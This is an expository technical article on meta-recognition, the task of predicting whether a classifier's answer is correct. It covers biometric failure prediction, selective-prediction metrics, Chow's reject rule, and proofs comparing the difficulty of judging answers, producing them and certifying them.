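# Meta-recognition: predicting whether a classifier's answer is correct

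## What meta-recognition is and how it is scored

Meta-recognition is the task of judging, for a single input, whether a recognition system's answer is correct. The system may match a face to a watch-list, a fingerprint to a set of records, or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. All such systems make mistakes, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one because both consist of a name and a score. An operator who could tell them apart would know when to take a second photograph and when to ignore the system's answer.

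Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) named and formally defined the task in *Meta-Recognition*, which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in August 2011. Others had worked on the problem before them, and many machine learning researchers still do, mostly under other names. All of this work faces the same puzzle, which is that judging an answer seems at least as hard as producing one. Knowing that an answer is wrong seems to require the right answer, and anyone who had that would not need the recognition system.

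### A camera at a door

A company might use a door camera to identify its 1,000 employees. It keeps one photograph of each, and these known identities form the gallery. When somebody walks up, the camera takes a picture, called the probe. The software compares the probe with every photograph in the gallery and computes a similarity score for each, say between 0 and 1. If the visitor is employee 212, the score against 212's photograph is the match score, and the other 999 are non-match scores.

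On a good day, employee 212 scores 0.81 and the runner-up scores 0.64, so the top answer is right. On a bad day (poor light, a new beard), 212 scores only 0.71 and employee 640, who looks a little like him, scores 0.74, so the top answer is wrong. In rank-1 recognition, only the top answer counts. Looser versions accept the right identity anywhere among the top few.

The company will also want a threshold, say 0.70, below which the software names nobody. The software may then make two further errors, turning away an employee whose photograph is in the gallery (a false rejection) or admitting a stranger under an employee's name (a false recognition). Raising the threshold makes false rejections more common and false recognitions less common. Scheirer and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold on the score gives a confidence that varies from probe to probe. A score of 0.72 is strong evidence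 of a match if the other 999 scores are near 0.3, but little evidence if hundreds of them are close to 0.7.

The software that names employees is the base classifier. A correctness predictor is any rule for predicting whether the base classifier's answer is right. The threshold is already a crude correctness predictor, and a more elaborate one is worth using only if it beats the threshold.

### The definition and its ancestry

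Under the 2011 definition, Y is a meta-recognition system for a recognition system X if Y receives information about the state of recognition from X, analyses how well X is performing, and adjusts the control information it sends back to X accordingly. Y can be a neural network, a statistical test, or a support vector machine (a trained classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible margin). At the company's door, Y would take the 1,000 scores, classify the top answer as doubtful, and have the camera try again.

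Boult, Scheirer and Rocha's (2011) patent application, *System And Appartus For Failure Prediction And Fusion In Classification And Recognition*, uses the same definition and lists what Y can do after it predicts a failure. Y can call an operator, combine the doubtful result with other data, discard the data, collect more, or change the settings under which X acquires its images. The application also distinguishes meta-recognition from the older practice of checking image quality. A quality check measures only the input, whereas meta-recognition uses what the recognition process produced from the input.

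Scheirer and colleagues asked whether such a system can automatically recognise a result as a success or a failure and, if so, whether it can attach a probability to that. They answered with a statistical test of whether the top score is an outlier among the probe's non-match scores.

The name comes from metacognition, the psychologists' term for "knowing about knowing". A student who notices that she finds history harder than mathematics, for example, can use that knowledge to plan her studying. Scheirer and colleagues adapted their definition from an existing account of metacognition in computers, which is why it includes control information. A correctness predictor that only reports a number satisfies just the half of the definition that control depends on, and the argument about difficulty concerns that half.

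Biometrics researchers worked on meta-recognition before it had that name, and called it failure prediction. For a long time they relied mostly on image quality. Very bad images do predict failure well, but otherwise quality is only loosely related to failure. Scheirer and colleagues cite work by Beveridge and others in which different quality measures failed to correlate with one another in their effect on face recognition, and in which out-of-focus images produced better match scores. Li and colleagues were the first to train a predictor on match scores. Riopka and Boult (2005) then shifted the assumed position of the eyes in each image by small amounts and trained a neural network on how the scores changed.

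Scheirer, Bendale and Boult extended this work in *Predicting Biometric Facial Recognition Failure with Similarity Surfaces and Support Vector Machines* (2008). They sorted the scores for each probe, computed differences between them, and trained support vector machines to separate successful matches from failed ones, with up to 2,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples per face-recognition algorithm. The most natural feature, the gap between the best and second-best scores, yielded a usable predictor by itself in only two of the experiments. The gaps between the best score and each of the next nine worked best overall. In a separate comparison on 12,000 outdoor images, they found that neither three image-quality measures nor a combination of them was suitable for predicting failure, while two predictors built on match scores did better. The best-performing technique was their own, so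 the margin deserves some caution, but the direction of the result agrees with the other work on quality.

### Four things to ask for

"Is this answer right?" can be a request for several different products, and they differ a great deal in what they cost.

The simplest form of meta-recognition is a verdict, a yes-or-no prediction of whether one answer is correct. The early biometric work dealt almost entirely with verdicts.

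A company with ten thousand answers and time to check only five hundred wants to rank the answers by reliability. To do this, it needs a confidence score for each answer. The scores can be on any scale and don't have to be probabilities, because only their order matters.

An insurer pricing the risk of a wrong identification needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is the second question of the 2011 paper.

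The most demanding standard is a certificate, which guarantees that a particular answer is correct if stated assumptions hold. *Reliable prediction* describes a setting of roughly this kind from learning theory, called "knows what it knows" learning. For each question, the learner must either give a prediction within a fixed distance of a good one or output a symbol for "no prediction". The guarantee applies only if one of the hypotheses available to the learner is a good one.

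In research on manipulated inputs, a robustness certificate usually guarantees that the classifier's answer will stay the same under any change to the input up to a certain size. A "certified" answer can therefore still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that what users expect from claims of "guaranteed" robustness can become a security risk.

A stronger output can often be converted into a weaker one. For example, calibrated probabilities can be turned into verdicts by answering "correct" whenever the probability exceeds one half. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a verdict doesn't include a probability, and scores can rank answers perfectly even when every score is wrong as a probability.

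### Three ways to be wrong

The base classifier's errors also differ in kind, and a predictor that catches one kind may miss another.

The error on employee 212 with his new beard was confusion among known classes. The right answer was in the gallery, but the software returned a different one. Many errors under distribution shift (a difference between a system's training data and the data it later receives) are also of this kind, because fog or a new camera changes the picture without changing who is in it.

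If a visitor has never worked at the company, every name in the gallery is wrong for her, and the only correct response is to abstain. Confidence may stay high in such cases. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021) gives the example of an image that belongs to none of the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but that an ImageNet classifier still classifies with high confidence. A closed-set test cannot reveal this failure because it contains only known classes, whereas an open-set test also includes unknown ones.

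The third cause is an opponent who chooses the input to produce an error. For example, somebody might wear glasses printed with a pattern computed to raise his score against employee 640. If he knows about the correctness predictor, he can choose a pattern that makes the predictor wrong too. An error rate averaged over ordinary mornings at the door is a poor guide to how often he would succeed.

Researchers have tended to study these causes separately, with different tests. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that these lines of research share the stated goal of catching a classifier's errors but measure different things. They mainly criticize research on unknown classes, which typically scores a method on whether it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones and ignores whether the classifier got them right.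 They imagine a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. If it sees a breed of ape that was missing from its training data and answers "ape", the image is an outlier but the answer is correct. A method that flags the image scores well at outlier detection even though it has wrongly predicted an error. If the classifier calls a familiar-looking bear an ape, the image counts as an inlier, and a method scores well for accepting it despite the wrong answer. Jaeger and colleagues instead define a failure as an input whose predicted class differs from its true class, whatever the input looks like. This is the right definition for meta-recognition, and results on outlier detection are relevant to it only to the extent that the outliers are also the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

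### Scoring five answers

Suppose the base classifier has given five answers, each with a confidence. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the system gives only the answers down to that row and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 25% |
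| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. If the system answers only the two of five inputs it is most confident about, and gets both right, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 0. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports on an image classifier that is right on about 95% of a standard test set. When it abstains on the fifth of the images it is least confident about, it is right on 99.5% of the rest.

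AUROC measures the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. Five are in the correct order, and in the sixth the right answer has a confidence of 0.70 and the wrong one 0.80. So AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Galil and colleagues note that psychologists who study metacognition have for decades used the closely related gamma correlation, which equals twice the AUROC minus one (here 0.67).

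Calibration is a separate matter. The mean confidence of the five answers is 0.79, but only 60% of them are right, so the classifier is overconfident. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For these same five answers, the error is 0.19 with one bin, 0.25 with five equal bins, and 0.37 with fifteen, the number Galil and colleagues use. Five answers are far too few for this measure, but even on large test sets the result depends somewhat on the bins.

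Halving all five confidences leaves AUROC at 0.83, because the order is the same, but the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident. Galil and colleagues compare two models that predict stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank its answers (AUROC 0.5). Model B is right 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated but ranks its answers perfectly, so an investor who acts only on its answers at 0.6 never loses.

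Verdicts need yet another score, since plain accuracy misleads. In one set of face-recognition results that Scheirer and colleagues used, the top answer was right for 462 of 517 probes. A predictor that pronounces every answer correct would therefore be right 89% of the time, and useless. Scheirer and colleagues report two error rates instead: the share of wrong answers that the predictor passes, and the share of right answers that it condemns. With a cut at 0.75, the five answers above give one half and one third. (Comparisons with the 2008 work need care, because Scheirer, Bendale and Boult attached nearly the same labels to these two rates the other way round.)

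Researchers disagree about which single number to trust. Jaeger and colleagues favour the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. For the five answers it is about 0.20, and lower is better. They object to AUROC because some methods alter the base classifier as well as the confidences, and a method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises AUROC. Galil and colleagues object, correctly, that the area depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. Model A scores 0.05 and model B about 0.23, so the measure ranks A higher even though A cannot judge its own answers. For choosing a system to install, Jaeger and colleagues have the better argument. AUROC is better for studying whether judging is harder than classifying, because that requires a score for the judging alone, but the base classifier must be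 the same for all the predictors being compared.

### Who says that judging is harder

Scheirer and colleagues do not make the claim in their 2011 paper. They ask whether one can predict success and failure, and conclude that one can do so rather well. They call the earlier trained predictors very effective, but found that there was no theory of why such predictors work.

The closest claim in their text is an argument they credit to Phillips and Beveridge, that a perfect measure of image quality would be equivalent to a perfect matching algorithm. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) makes a formal claim about manipulated inputs. Tramèr compares ordinary classifiers with classifiers that may also reject an input, and proves by reduction that a robust version of either can be converted into a robust version of the other, with some trade-offs.

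The unqualified claim that judging an answer is harder than producing one thus rests mostly on the intuition that rejecting a wrong name requires knowing the right one. The opposite intuition is that the judge has much less to get right, because a verdict has two possible values while the gallery holds a thousand names. People can often tell that they don't know an answer without having any idea what it is. Choosing between these intuitions requires specifying what the judge must deliver and whether "harder" refers to the lowest achievable error, the number of labelled examples needed to reach it, or the computing time.

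## Proofs: is judging correctness harder than classifying?

A short proof can answer this question if the predictor outputs a verdict (correct or incorrect) and "harder" means that the lowest achievable error is higher. Suppose that the correctness predictor and any rival classifier use the same inputs, and that the error of each is the share of inputs on which it is wrong. The next three arguments (reversal, referee and enumeration) are not published theorems, but they are simple enough to check by hand.

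### Two classes: reversing the condemned answers

Suppose a base classifier has only two possible answers, such as a camera that labels each visitor "employee" or "stranger", and a predictor judges each label "correct" or "wrong". The two can be combined into a new classifier that keeps the label when the predictor judges it "correct" and switches to the other label when the predictor judges it "wrong".

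If the verdict is right, the new classifier keeps a right label or replaces a wrong one with the only alternative, which must be right. If the verdict is wrong, the new classifier replaces a right label with the wrong one or keeps a wrong label. The new classifier is therefore wrong on exactly the inputs where the verdict is wrong. For example, a predictor with 4% error gives a classifier with 4% error, regardless of the base classifier's accuracy.

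The construction also works in reverse. With two classes, any classifier with 4% error can be used to build a judge with 4% error, which calls the base classifier's answer correct when the two classifiers agree and wrong when they differ. The lowest achievable error is therefore the same for judging as for classifying.

This result partly supports the suspicion that anyone who could judge a system's answers would not need the system. If the base classifier errs on 10% of inputs, a predictor that calls every answer correct also errs on 10%. If another predictor errs on fewer, reversing the answers it calls wrong produces a better classifier than the original.

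A predictor can still be useful without passing that test. Suppose the base classifier is right on 980 of 1,000 inputs, and a predictor flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 49 of the right ones as wrong. It makes 53 mistakes, compared with 20 for a predictor that labels every answer correct, and reversing the flagged answers would add more errors than it fixed. But if the system abstains on the 65 flagged answers, only 4 of the remaining 935 are wrong, and selective risk falls from 2% to 0.4%.

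Labelled examples convert just as easily. With two classes, if you know whether the classifier's answer is right, you also know the correct label, so a training set for one task can be turned into a training set for the other. But the patterns to learn may differ. For example, the camera might be wrong about everyone who arrives at dusk. A learner that considers only simple rules would find that pattern sooner than the difference between employees and strangers if that difference is complicated.

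### Many classes: a second classifier as referee

With 1,000 names in the gallery, reversing a wrong answer no longer gives the right one, because "not 640" leaves 999 possibilities. But a classifier can still be used to judge correctness. We count the base classifier's answer as correct if a second classifier gives the same name, and as wrong otherwise. Whenever the second classifier is right, this verdict is right too, because the base classifier is correct exactly when it gives the same name. A 95%-accurate second classifier therefore judges a 90%-accurate base classifier with at most 5% error.

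The exact figure is often lower, because two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree, and then the verdict "wrong" is right:

verdict error = P(referee wrong) − P(both wrong, with different names)

The best possible classifier can serve as the referee, so optimal verdicts never have a higher error than optimal classification. The same argument applies to sample complexity, since a training procedure that reaches 5% classification error from 10,000 labelled examples also gives verdicts with at most 5% error from the same examples. The extra computing time is one run of the referee per input. If both tasks have the same target error, the unqualified claim that judging correctness is harder than classifying is therefore false for verdicts in all three senses of "harder".

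A company that owned a better classifier would of course install it. The more practical case is a referee no better than the base classifier. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong name only once:

| Base classifier | Referee | Inputs | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 810 | correct | yes |
| right | wrong | 90 | wrong | no |
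| wrong | right | 90 | wrong | yes |
| wrong | wrong, different name | 9 | wrong | yes |
| wrong | wrong, same name | 1 | correct | no |

The verdict error is 9.1%, hardly better than the 10% from accepting every answer as correct. But the referee is excellent for abstention. If the system answers only when the classifier and referee agree, it answers 811 inputs and gets one wrong.

The errors of real classifiers are rarely so independent. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) study a referee of this kind, which they call a check model. It has to agree with the base classifier where the base classifier is right and disagree where it is wrong. They observe that the first condition usually holds approximately, because both models learn from the same training data, but the second often fails because the check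 model repeats the base classifier's mistakes.

Their remedy is an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions vary. The ensemble flags the base classifier's answer when too few members agree with it. This can work even if no member predicts the right answer. If a photograph shows an object absent from the training data, the members give different answers, and most differ from the base classifier's. This is how the ensemble exploits the second term of the formula above. The method then gives each flagged input a label other than the base classifier's, trains a new ensemble partly on those labels, and repeats.

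Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the number of misjudged inputs under three conditions. The ensemble must make few errors where the base classifier is right, it must mostly disagree with the classifier on inputs already flagged, and on the remaining errors its members must either be right or disagree with each other. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, one version of the method improved the F1 score for error detection by at least 4.7% over existing methods. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged.) The bound explains why the method works when it does, but it can't be used to guarantee results on a new batch of photographs, because checking the last condition requires knowing which answers are wrong.

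### Trying every name in turn

A more powerful predictor could judge any name proposed for a photograph, not only the one the base classifier chose. If its verdicts were perfect, proposing each employee's name in turn until one passed would give perfect classification. On a closed set of 1,000 names, this takes at most 999 verdicts, since the last name follows by elimination. On an open set, it takes at most 1,000, and a visitor for whom every name fails is a stranger.

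A perfect judge of one fixed classifier yields much less. If the base classifier is 90% accurate, the system can answer 90% of inputs without error and identify the other 10% as inputs where its first choice is wrong. It could try the runner-up there. If the runner-up is right half of the time, accuracy rises to 95% but no further, because the judge evaluates only first choices. The intuition that rejecting a wrong name requires knowing the right one fits the judge of every name, but a perfect judge of one classifier may show only that the visitor is not employee 640.

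Enumeration also takes time. Trying a thousand names is practical, but if the answer is a string of twenty letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ candidates, too many to try even with an instant and perfect judge. Judging an answer may take far less computing time than producing it. Computer scientists believe this is true of the NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a quick general method of solving these problems or proved that none exists.

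### The limit set by the input

Some errors remain no matter how much data and computing time are available, because the input does not determine the answer. Suppose that of all photographs exactly like a given blurred one, 40% show employee 212, 35% show employee 640 and 25% show employee 31. The best classifier names 212 and is wrong on 60% of these photographs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) gives the general rule of assigning each input to its most probable class. The error rate of this rule is the Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier can reach with the same input features if it must always answer.

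The answer "212" is wrong 60% of the time, so the best prediction is that it is wrong, and this prediction is itself mistaken 40% of the time. No other answer is better, since "640" would be wrong 65% of the time. An ideal predictor therefore predicts that the ideal classifier's answer is wrong, even though both do as well as possible given the photograph.

If the base classifier's answer has probability p of being right, the best verdict on whether it is right errs with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is never more than the error probability of choosing the most probable class. If the answer is the most probable class, that error probability is 1 − p. If it isn't, that error probability is at least p, because it includes the probability that the answer is right. With two classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least one half, so an ideal predictor never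 has reason to judge an ideal classifier's answer wrong. With three or more classes, the most probable class can have a probability below one half, in which case the best verdict is "wrong" even though no other answer is more likely to be right.

The classifier's error can be much larger than the predictor's. If half of the visitors are photographed in perfect light and the other half in complete darkness, where each could equally well be any of the 1,000 employees, the best classifier is wrong on 49.95% of all visitors. A predictor that labels the classifier's answer correct for every bright photograph and incorrect for every dark one is wrong on only 0.05%. It also ranks correct answers above incorrect ones almost perfectly.

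Now suppose instead that the most probable name for every photograph has a probability of 0.9. Nothing in the photographs separates right answers from wrong ones, so even an ideal predictor is like the stock-market model A, perfectly calibrated but unable to rank its answers. No certificate is possible for these photographs, because none of the names is certain. Whether a useful ranking exists depends on how much the uncertainty varies across inputs, which the classifier's accuracy doesn't determine.

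### When to abstain: Chow's rule

A system can get its error below the Bayes error by abstaining on some inputs. Under the optimal rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, the system abstains if the highest class probability is below a threshold and otherwise gives the most probable class. As Fumera and colleagues explain, the highest class probability is the chance that the most probable class is correct, so for any given number of abstentions the rule drops the answers most likely to be wrong.

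The threshold can be derived from the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for an abstention. The expected penalty for answering is 1 minus the highest class probability, so the system should abstain when that probability is at most 1 − c. The rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) has the same form. If the penalty for calling a guard is a fifth of the penalty for a wrong identification, the threshold is 0.8. For the blurred photograph, where the best name has a probability of 0.40, the system should call the guard if c is at most 0.6. At c = 0.5, the system abstains exactly when the best verdict on its answer is "wrong" (apart from ties).

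A company may prefer to set a limit on errors rather than a penalty for abstaining. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three formulations: a fixed penalty per abstention, the greatest coverage for a guaranteed selective risk, and the lowest selective risk for a guaranteed coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same strategy, a Bayes-optimal classifier with a selection rule that may include a random choice. When many inputs fall on the threshold, randomness lets the system meet its target exactly. A single uncertainty score per input is enough to construct the rule.

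Optimal abstention needs only a ranking and a cut-off, not calibrated probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of c = 0.2. The system should answer once the probability of a class is known to exceed 0.8, whether the exact value is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are exactly right, and in practice they are estimates. Fumera and colleagues give an example in which two classes overlap. In the overlap, the estimates for one class are too high, so the system accepts answers it should decline. The estimates for the other class are too low, so it declines answers it should accept. Raising a single threshold helps with the first class but hurts with the second. They therefore propose a separate threshold for each class and prove that, at any abstention rate,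 some set of thresholds gives accuracy at least as high as Chow's rule. This guarantee is weak because setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule itself.

They also tested the proposal on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes such as carrots and bare soil. For two types of classifier and abstention rates up to 20%, a separate threshold for each class did better than a single threshold. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy, which favours the rule with five adjustable numbers over the rule with one. The experiment shows that better thresholds existed for those pixels, but not whether anybody could have found them beforehand.

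When a classifier's probabilities are estimates, it can have reason to abstain either because the input is ambiguous or because its estimates for that input are wrong. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal abstention rule in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated class probabilities are from the true ones. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks, the expected loss on an input is this divergence, which reflects the model's error, plus the entropy of the true probabilities, which reflects the input's ambiguity. The divergence term gives some support to the intuition that judging correctness is at least as hard as classifying, because computing it exactly would require the true probabilities, and a model that had those would have no error to detect.

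A predictor can still learn the signs of such mistakes from examples. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) uses a statistical test to decide between two hypotheses, that the answer is right or that it is wrong, with all the classifier's estimated probabilities as evidence. If errors tend to produce a characteristic pattern in those probabilities, the test can detect them even when the classifier is overconfident.

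### Perfect quality measures and perfect matchers

Phillips and Beveridge (2009), in *An Introduction to Biometric-completeness*, call a problem biometric-complete if solving it is equivalent to solving a biometric recognition problem. To call judging biometric-complete is therefore to claim that it is as hard as recognising. They modelled the term on "AI-complete", an informal label for problems as hard as artificial intelligence in general. Phillips, in *Using Challenge Problems to advance the Technology and Science of Biometrics*, also compares it to NP-completeness, and notes that of the three, only NP-completeness has a formal definition.

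One proof uses image quality as its example. The model has a verification algorithm A, which decides whether two images show the same person, and a quality measure Q. The main result is that finding a perfect quality measure for any algorithm is equivalent to finding a perfect verification algorithm.

Because verification has only two possible answers, the reversal argument gives a short derivation of this equivalence (a reconstruction, not the original proof). A quality measure Q is perfect for A if it marks a pair of images "good" exactly when A's decision on that pair is right. Given such a Q, keeping A's decision on the good pairs and reversing it on the others gives a perfect verifier. Conversely, given a perfect verifier, marking a pair "good" exactly when A agrees with the verifier gives a perfect quality measure for A.

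Phillips and Beveridge state that a perfect quality measure is also equivalent to solving identification, for both closed and open sets. One direction follows because a perfect verifier can compare the probe with each gallery photograph in turn.

They also prove that no universal perfect quality measure exists. This follows from the same definition of "perfect". If two algorithms disagree about whether even one pair of photographs shows the same person, exactly one of them is right about that pair. A measure that is perfect for the first algorithm must therefore give the pair the opposite mark from a measure that is perfect for the second, so no single measure can be perfect for both.

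The impossibility applies only to measures that don't depend on the algorithm being judged. A predictor that uses the algorithm's own scores, as Scheirer and colleagues proposed, can make different predictions for different algorithms on the same pair. This is a good theoretical reason to use scores as well as pictures, but the scores may still not contain enough information.

### From perfect predictors to ordinary ones

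Scheirer and colleagues interpreted the equivalence as limiting how well quality can predict correctness. How tight those limits are depends on the task, because two problems can be equivalent when solved perfectly but differ greatly when solved approximately.

For verification, the bound is exact at every level of error, since reversing the answers labeled wrong by a predictor with 3% error gives a verifier with 3% error. A quality measure that uses only one of the two photographs has less information, so it can't be expected to do as well.

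In identification, a predictor that judges proposed names almost perfectly can still make a mediocre classifier. Suppose it always passes the right name and passes each wrong name with a probability of only 0.1%, independently of the others. It is more than 99.9% accurate on proposed names. But if it is used to search a gallery of 1,000 in random order, accepting the first name that passes, the search returns the right name only about 63% of the time, because a wrong name often passes before the right one is tested. The example of the visitors in the dark shows the same gap between judging and classifying, since nearly perfect verdicts were possible there even though half of the names were bound to be wrong.

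So biometric-completeness is no evidence that a useful predictor is out of reach. Phillips warns that pushing prediction too hard means facing the full difficulty of identification, but adds that approximate solutions are acceptable, as they are for NP-complete problems. He also describes how widely performance varies. In a 2006 face-recognition test with 9,803 target and 9,803 query images taken in uncontrolled conditions, 80% of the true pairs were accepted at a setting that accepted one in a thousand false pairs, but the rate ranged from 98% on an easy subset to 15% on a hard one. Phillips asked what to ask about the images to predict this variation, and considered the problem unsolved. His question concerns average performance on a set of images, which is easier to predict than whether the decision on each pair is correct.

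In *On the Existence of Face Quality Measures*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2013) defined an "oracle" quality measure, the best one possible, and approximated it with a procedure called greedy pruned ordering. This gave them a best-case upper bound for traditional quality measures. They also assessed 12 commonly proposed measures. The bound is more useful to anyone building an imperfect predictor than an equivalence between two perfect solutions, because it estimates how much improvement is still possible.

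### Finding an error without being able to correct it

*Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) compares rules that detect a trained model's errors with rules that correct them. A detecting rule deletes a label when some condition holds, and a correcting rule replaces it with another. In the paper's example, a model assigns each car a make and a country of origin. If it labels a car both "toyota" and "us", a detecting rule can delete "toyota", and a correcting rule can change it to "dodge". The detecting rule relies on the contradiction between the two labels, which shows that at least one is wrong but not what the true make is.

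They call a condition error-detecting if the model's precision (the share of its "toyota" labels that are right) is no higher when the condition holds than overall. They prove that this is so exactly when deleting the affected labels leaves precision the same or better. The size of the gain is

gain in precision = K × (error rate under the condition − overall error rate)

where K is the number of "toyota" labels that meet the condition divided by the number that don't. The proof assumes no independence between the condition and the errors.

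Suppose the model labels 1,000 cars "toyota" and is right about 900. The condition holds for 100 of these, and 60 of those 100 are wrong. K is 100/900 and the difference in error rates is 0.60 − 0.10, so deleting the 100 labels raises precision by about 5.6 percentage points, from 90% to 95.6%. Deletion alone can never raise recall, the share of Toyotas that the model finds. Here it removes 40 right labels, so if the collection contains 1,200 Toyotas, recall drops from 75% to 71.7%.

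Suppose we now try to correct the 100 deleted labels, and 40 of the cars are Toyotas, 35 are Dodges and 25 are Fords, the same proportions as for the blurred photograph. Calling them all Dodges makes 35 labels right, whereas "toyota" was right for 40. Of the labels the condition flagged, 60% were wrong, but no single new label improves on the old one. Shakarian and colleagues use this to explain why detecting errors had often seemed easier than correcting them in earlier work with such rules. They call that observation anecdotal, and earlier results are mixed. Correction improved recall over single models in one study but was less effective in another, which had five classes.

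They also prove that relabelling lowers a label's precision if the label is right less often for the relabelled cars than for the cars that already had it. For example, if 500 cars are already labelled "dodge" with 80% precision, adding these 100 cars lowers the precision to 72.5%.

Despite the theorem, relabelling can still raise total accuracy. If the numbers are swapped, so that 40 of the 100 cars are Dodges and 35 are Toyotas, relabelling still lowers precision for "dodge", to 73.3%, but the model gets five more labels right. Relabelling raises total accuracy whenever the new label is more probable than the old one under the condition, regardless of how it affects the precision of a single class.

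A condition counts as error-detecting if the labels that meet it are wrong more often than average. For example, if 30% of those labels are wrong, against 10% overall, deleting them raises precision. With only two classes, reversing them would make 70 right labels wrong for every 30 it corrected. Reversal would help if 60% of them were wrong. Error detection is therefore enough to justify abstaining, but not to conclude that the answers are wrong.

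## Proofs: what it costs to certify that an answer is correct

A certificate has to prove that one particular answer is right, given the stated assumptions. Learning theorists have calculated how hard this is, mostly by the number of labelled examples it takes. By that measure, certifying an answer is harder than producing one. For some simple rules it takes only slightly more examples, and for others no number of examples is enough.

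### Learning with errors and learning without them

The standard mathematical model of learning from examples is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown rule labels every input positive or negative. The learner doesn't know the rule, but it does know a hypothesis class that contains it, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane into a positive and a negative side. It receives n labelled examples drawn at random and chooses a rule of its own. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule must err on at most a share ε of new inputs from the same source. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, give the number of examples needed as proportional to

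(k + log(1/δ)) / ε

where k is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of examples.

A PAC learner with 1% error does not indicate which 1% of inputs it gets wrong. Its rule can check another classifier's answers, but it cannot certify that any particular answer is correct.

In 1988 Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed a stricter model, reliable and probably useful (RPU) learning. A reliable learner may say "I don't know", but every answer it does give must be right, whatever training examples it received. The learner is probably useful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This second condition is needed because a learner that always abstains is never wrong. An unlucky set of training examples can only make an RPU learner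 abstain more often.

RPU learning needs at least as many examples as PAC learning. If an RPU learner abstains on at most 1% of inputs, replacing each "I don't know" with a guess gives a rule that errs on at most 1%. The number of extra examples needed to certify answers is therefore the difference between what RPU learning and PAC learning require.

### Where a certificate is possible

After seeing the examples, the learner can discard every hypothesis that gets one of them wrong. The hypotheses that remain are called the version space. The agreement region is the set of inputs that they all label the same way, and the disagreement region is the rest.

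A learner can certify answers only in the agreement region. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) includes a short proof. The true rule fits all the examples, so it is in the version space. If every hypothesis there gives an input the same label, so does the true rule, and the label is correct. But if two of the hypotheses disagree about an input, either could be the true rule. Any label the learner gives would be wrong in one of the two cases, so a learner that must never err has to abstain. Only further examples or stronger assumptions can enlarge the region, not more computing time.

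The same test works for a base classifier of any design. Its answer is certifiably right if the input is in the agreement region and the answer matches the label that every hypothesis in the version space gives. With more than two classes, an answer can sometimes be certified wrong without knowing the right one. If some remaining hypotheses predict employee 212 and others predict employee 31, but none predicts employee 640, then 640 is wrong.

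Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener revived the model in 2010 under the name perfect selective classification. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the best coverage such a classifier can reach as the probability that a new input falls outside the disagreement region. The same region is important in active learning, where the learner sees unlabelled inputs and tries to request few labels. One well-known strategy requests a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, which is exactly when a certifying learner would abstain. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that a classifier might abstain less than this if it only needs a high probability of making no errors.

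### A threshold and an interval

Suppose a substance is toxic above some unknown dose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests show that doses of 0.2 and 0.4 are safe and doses of 0.7 and 0.9 are toxic. Every threshold that fits these results lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The learner can certify that 0.3 is safe and that 0.8 is toxic, but it must abstain on 0.5.

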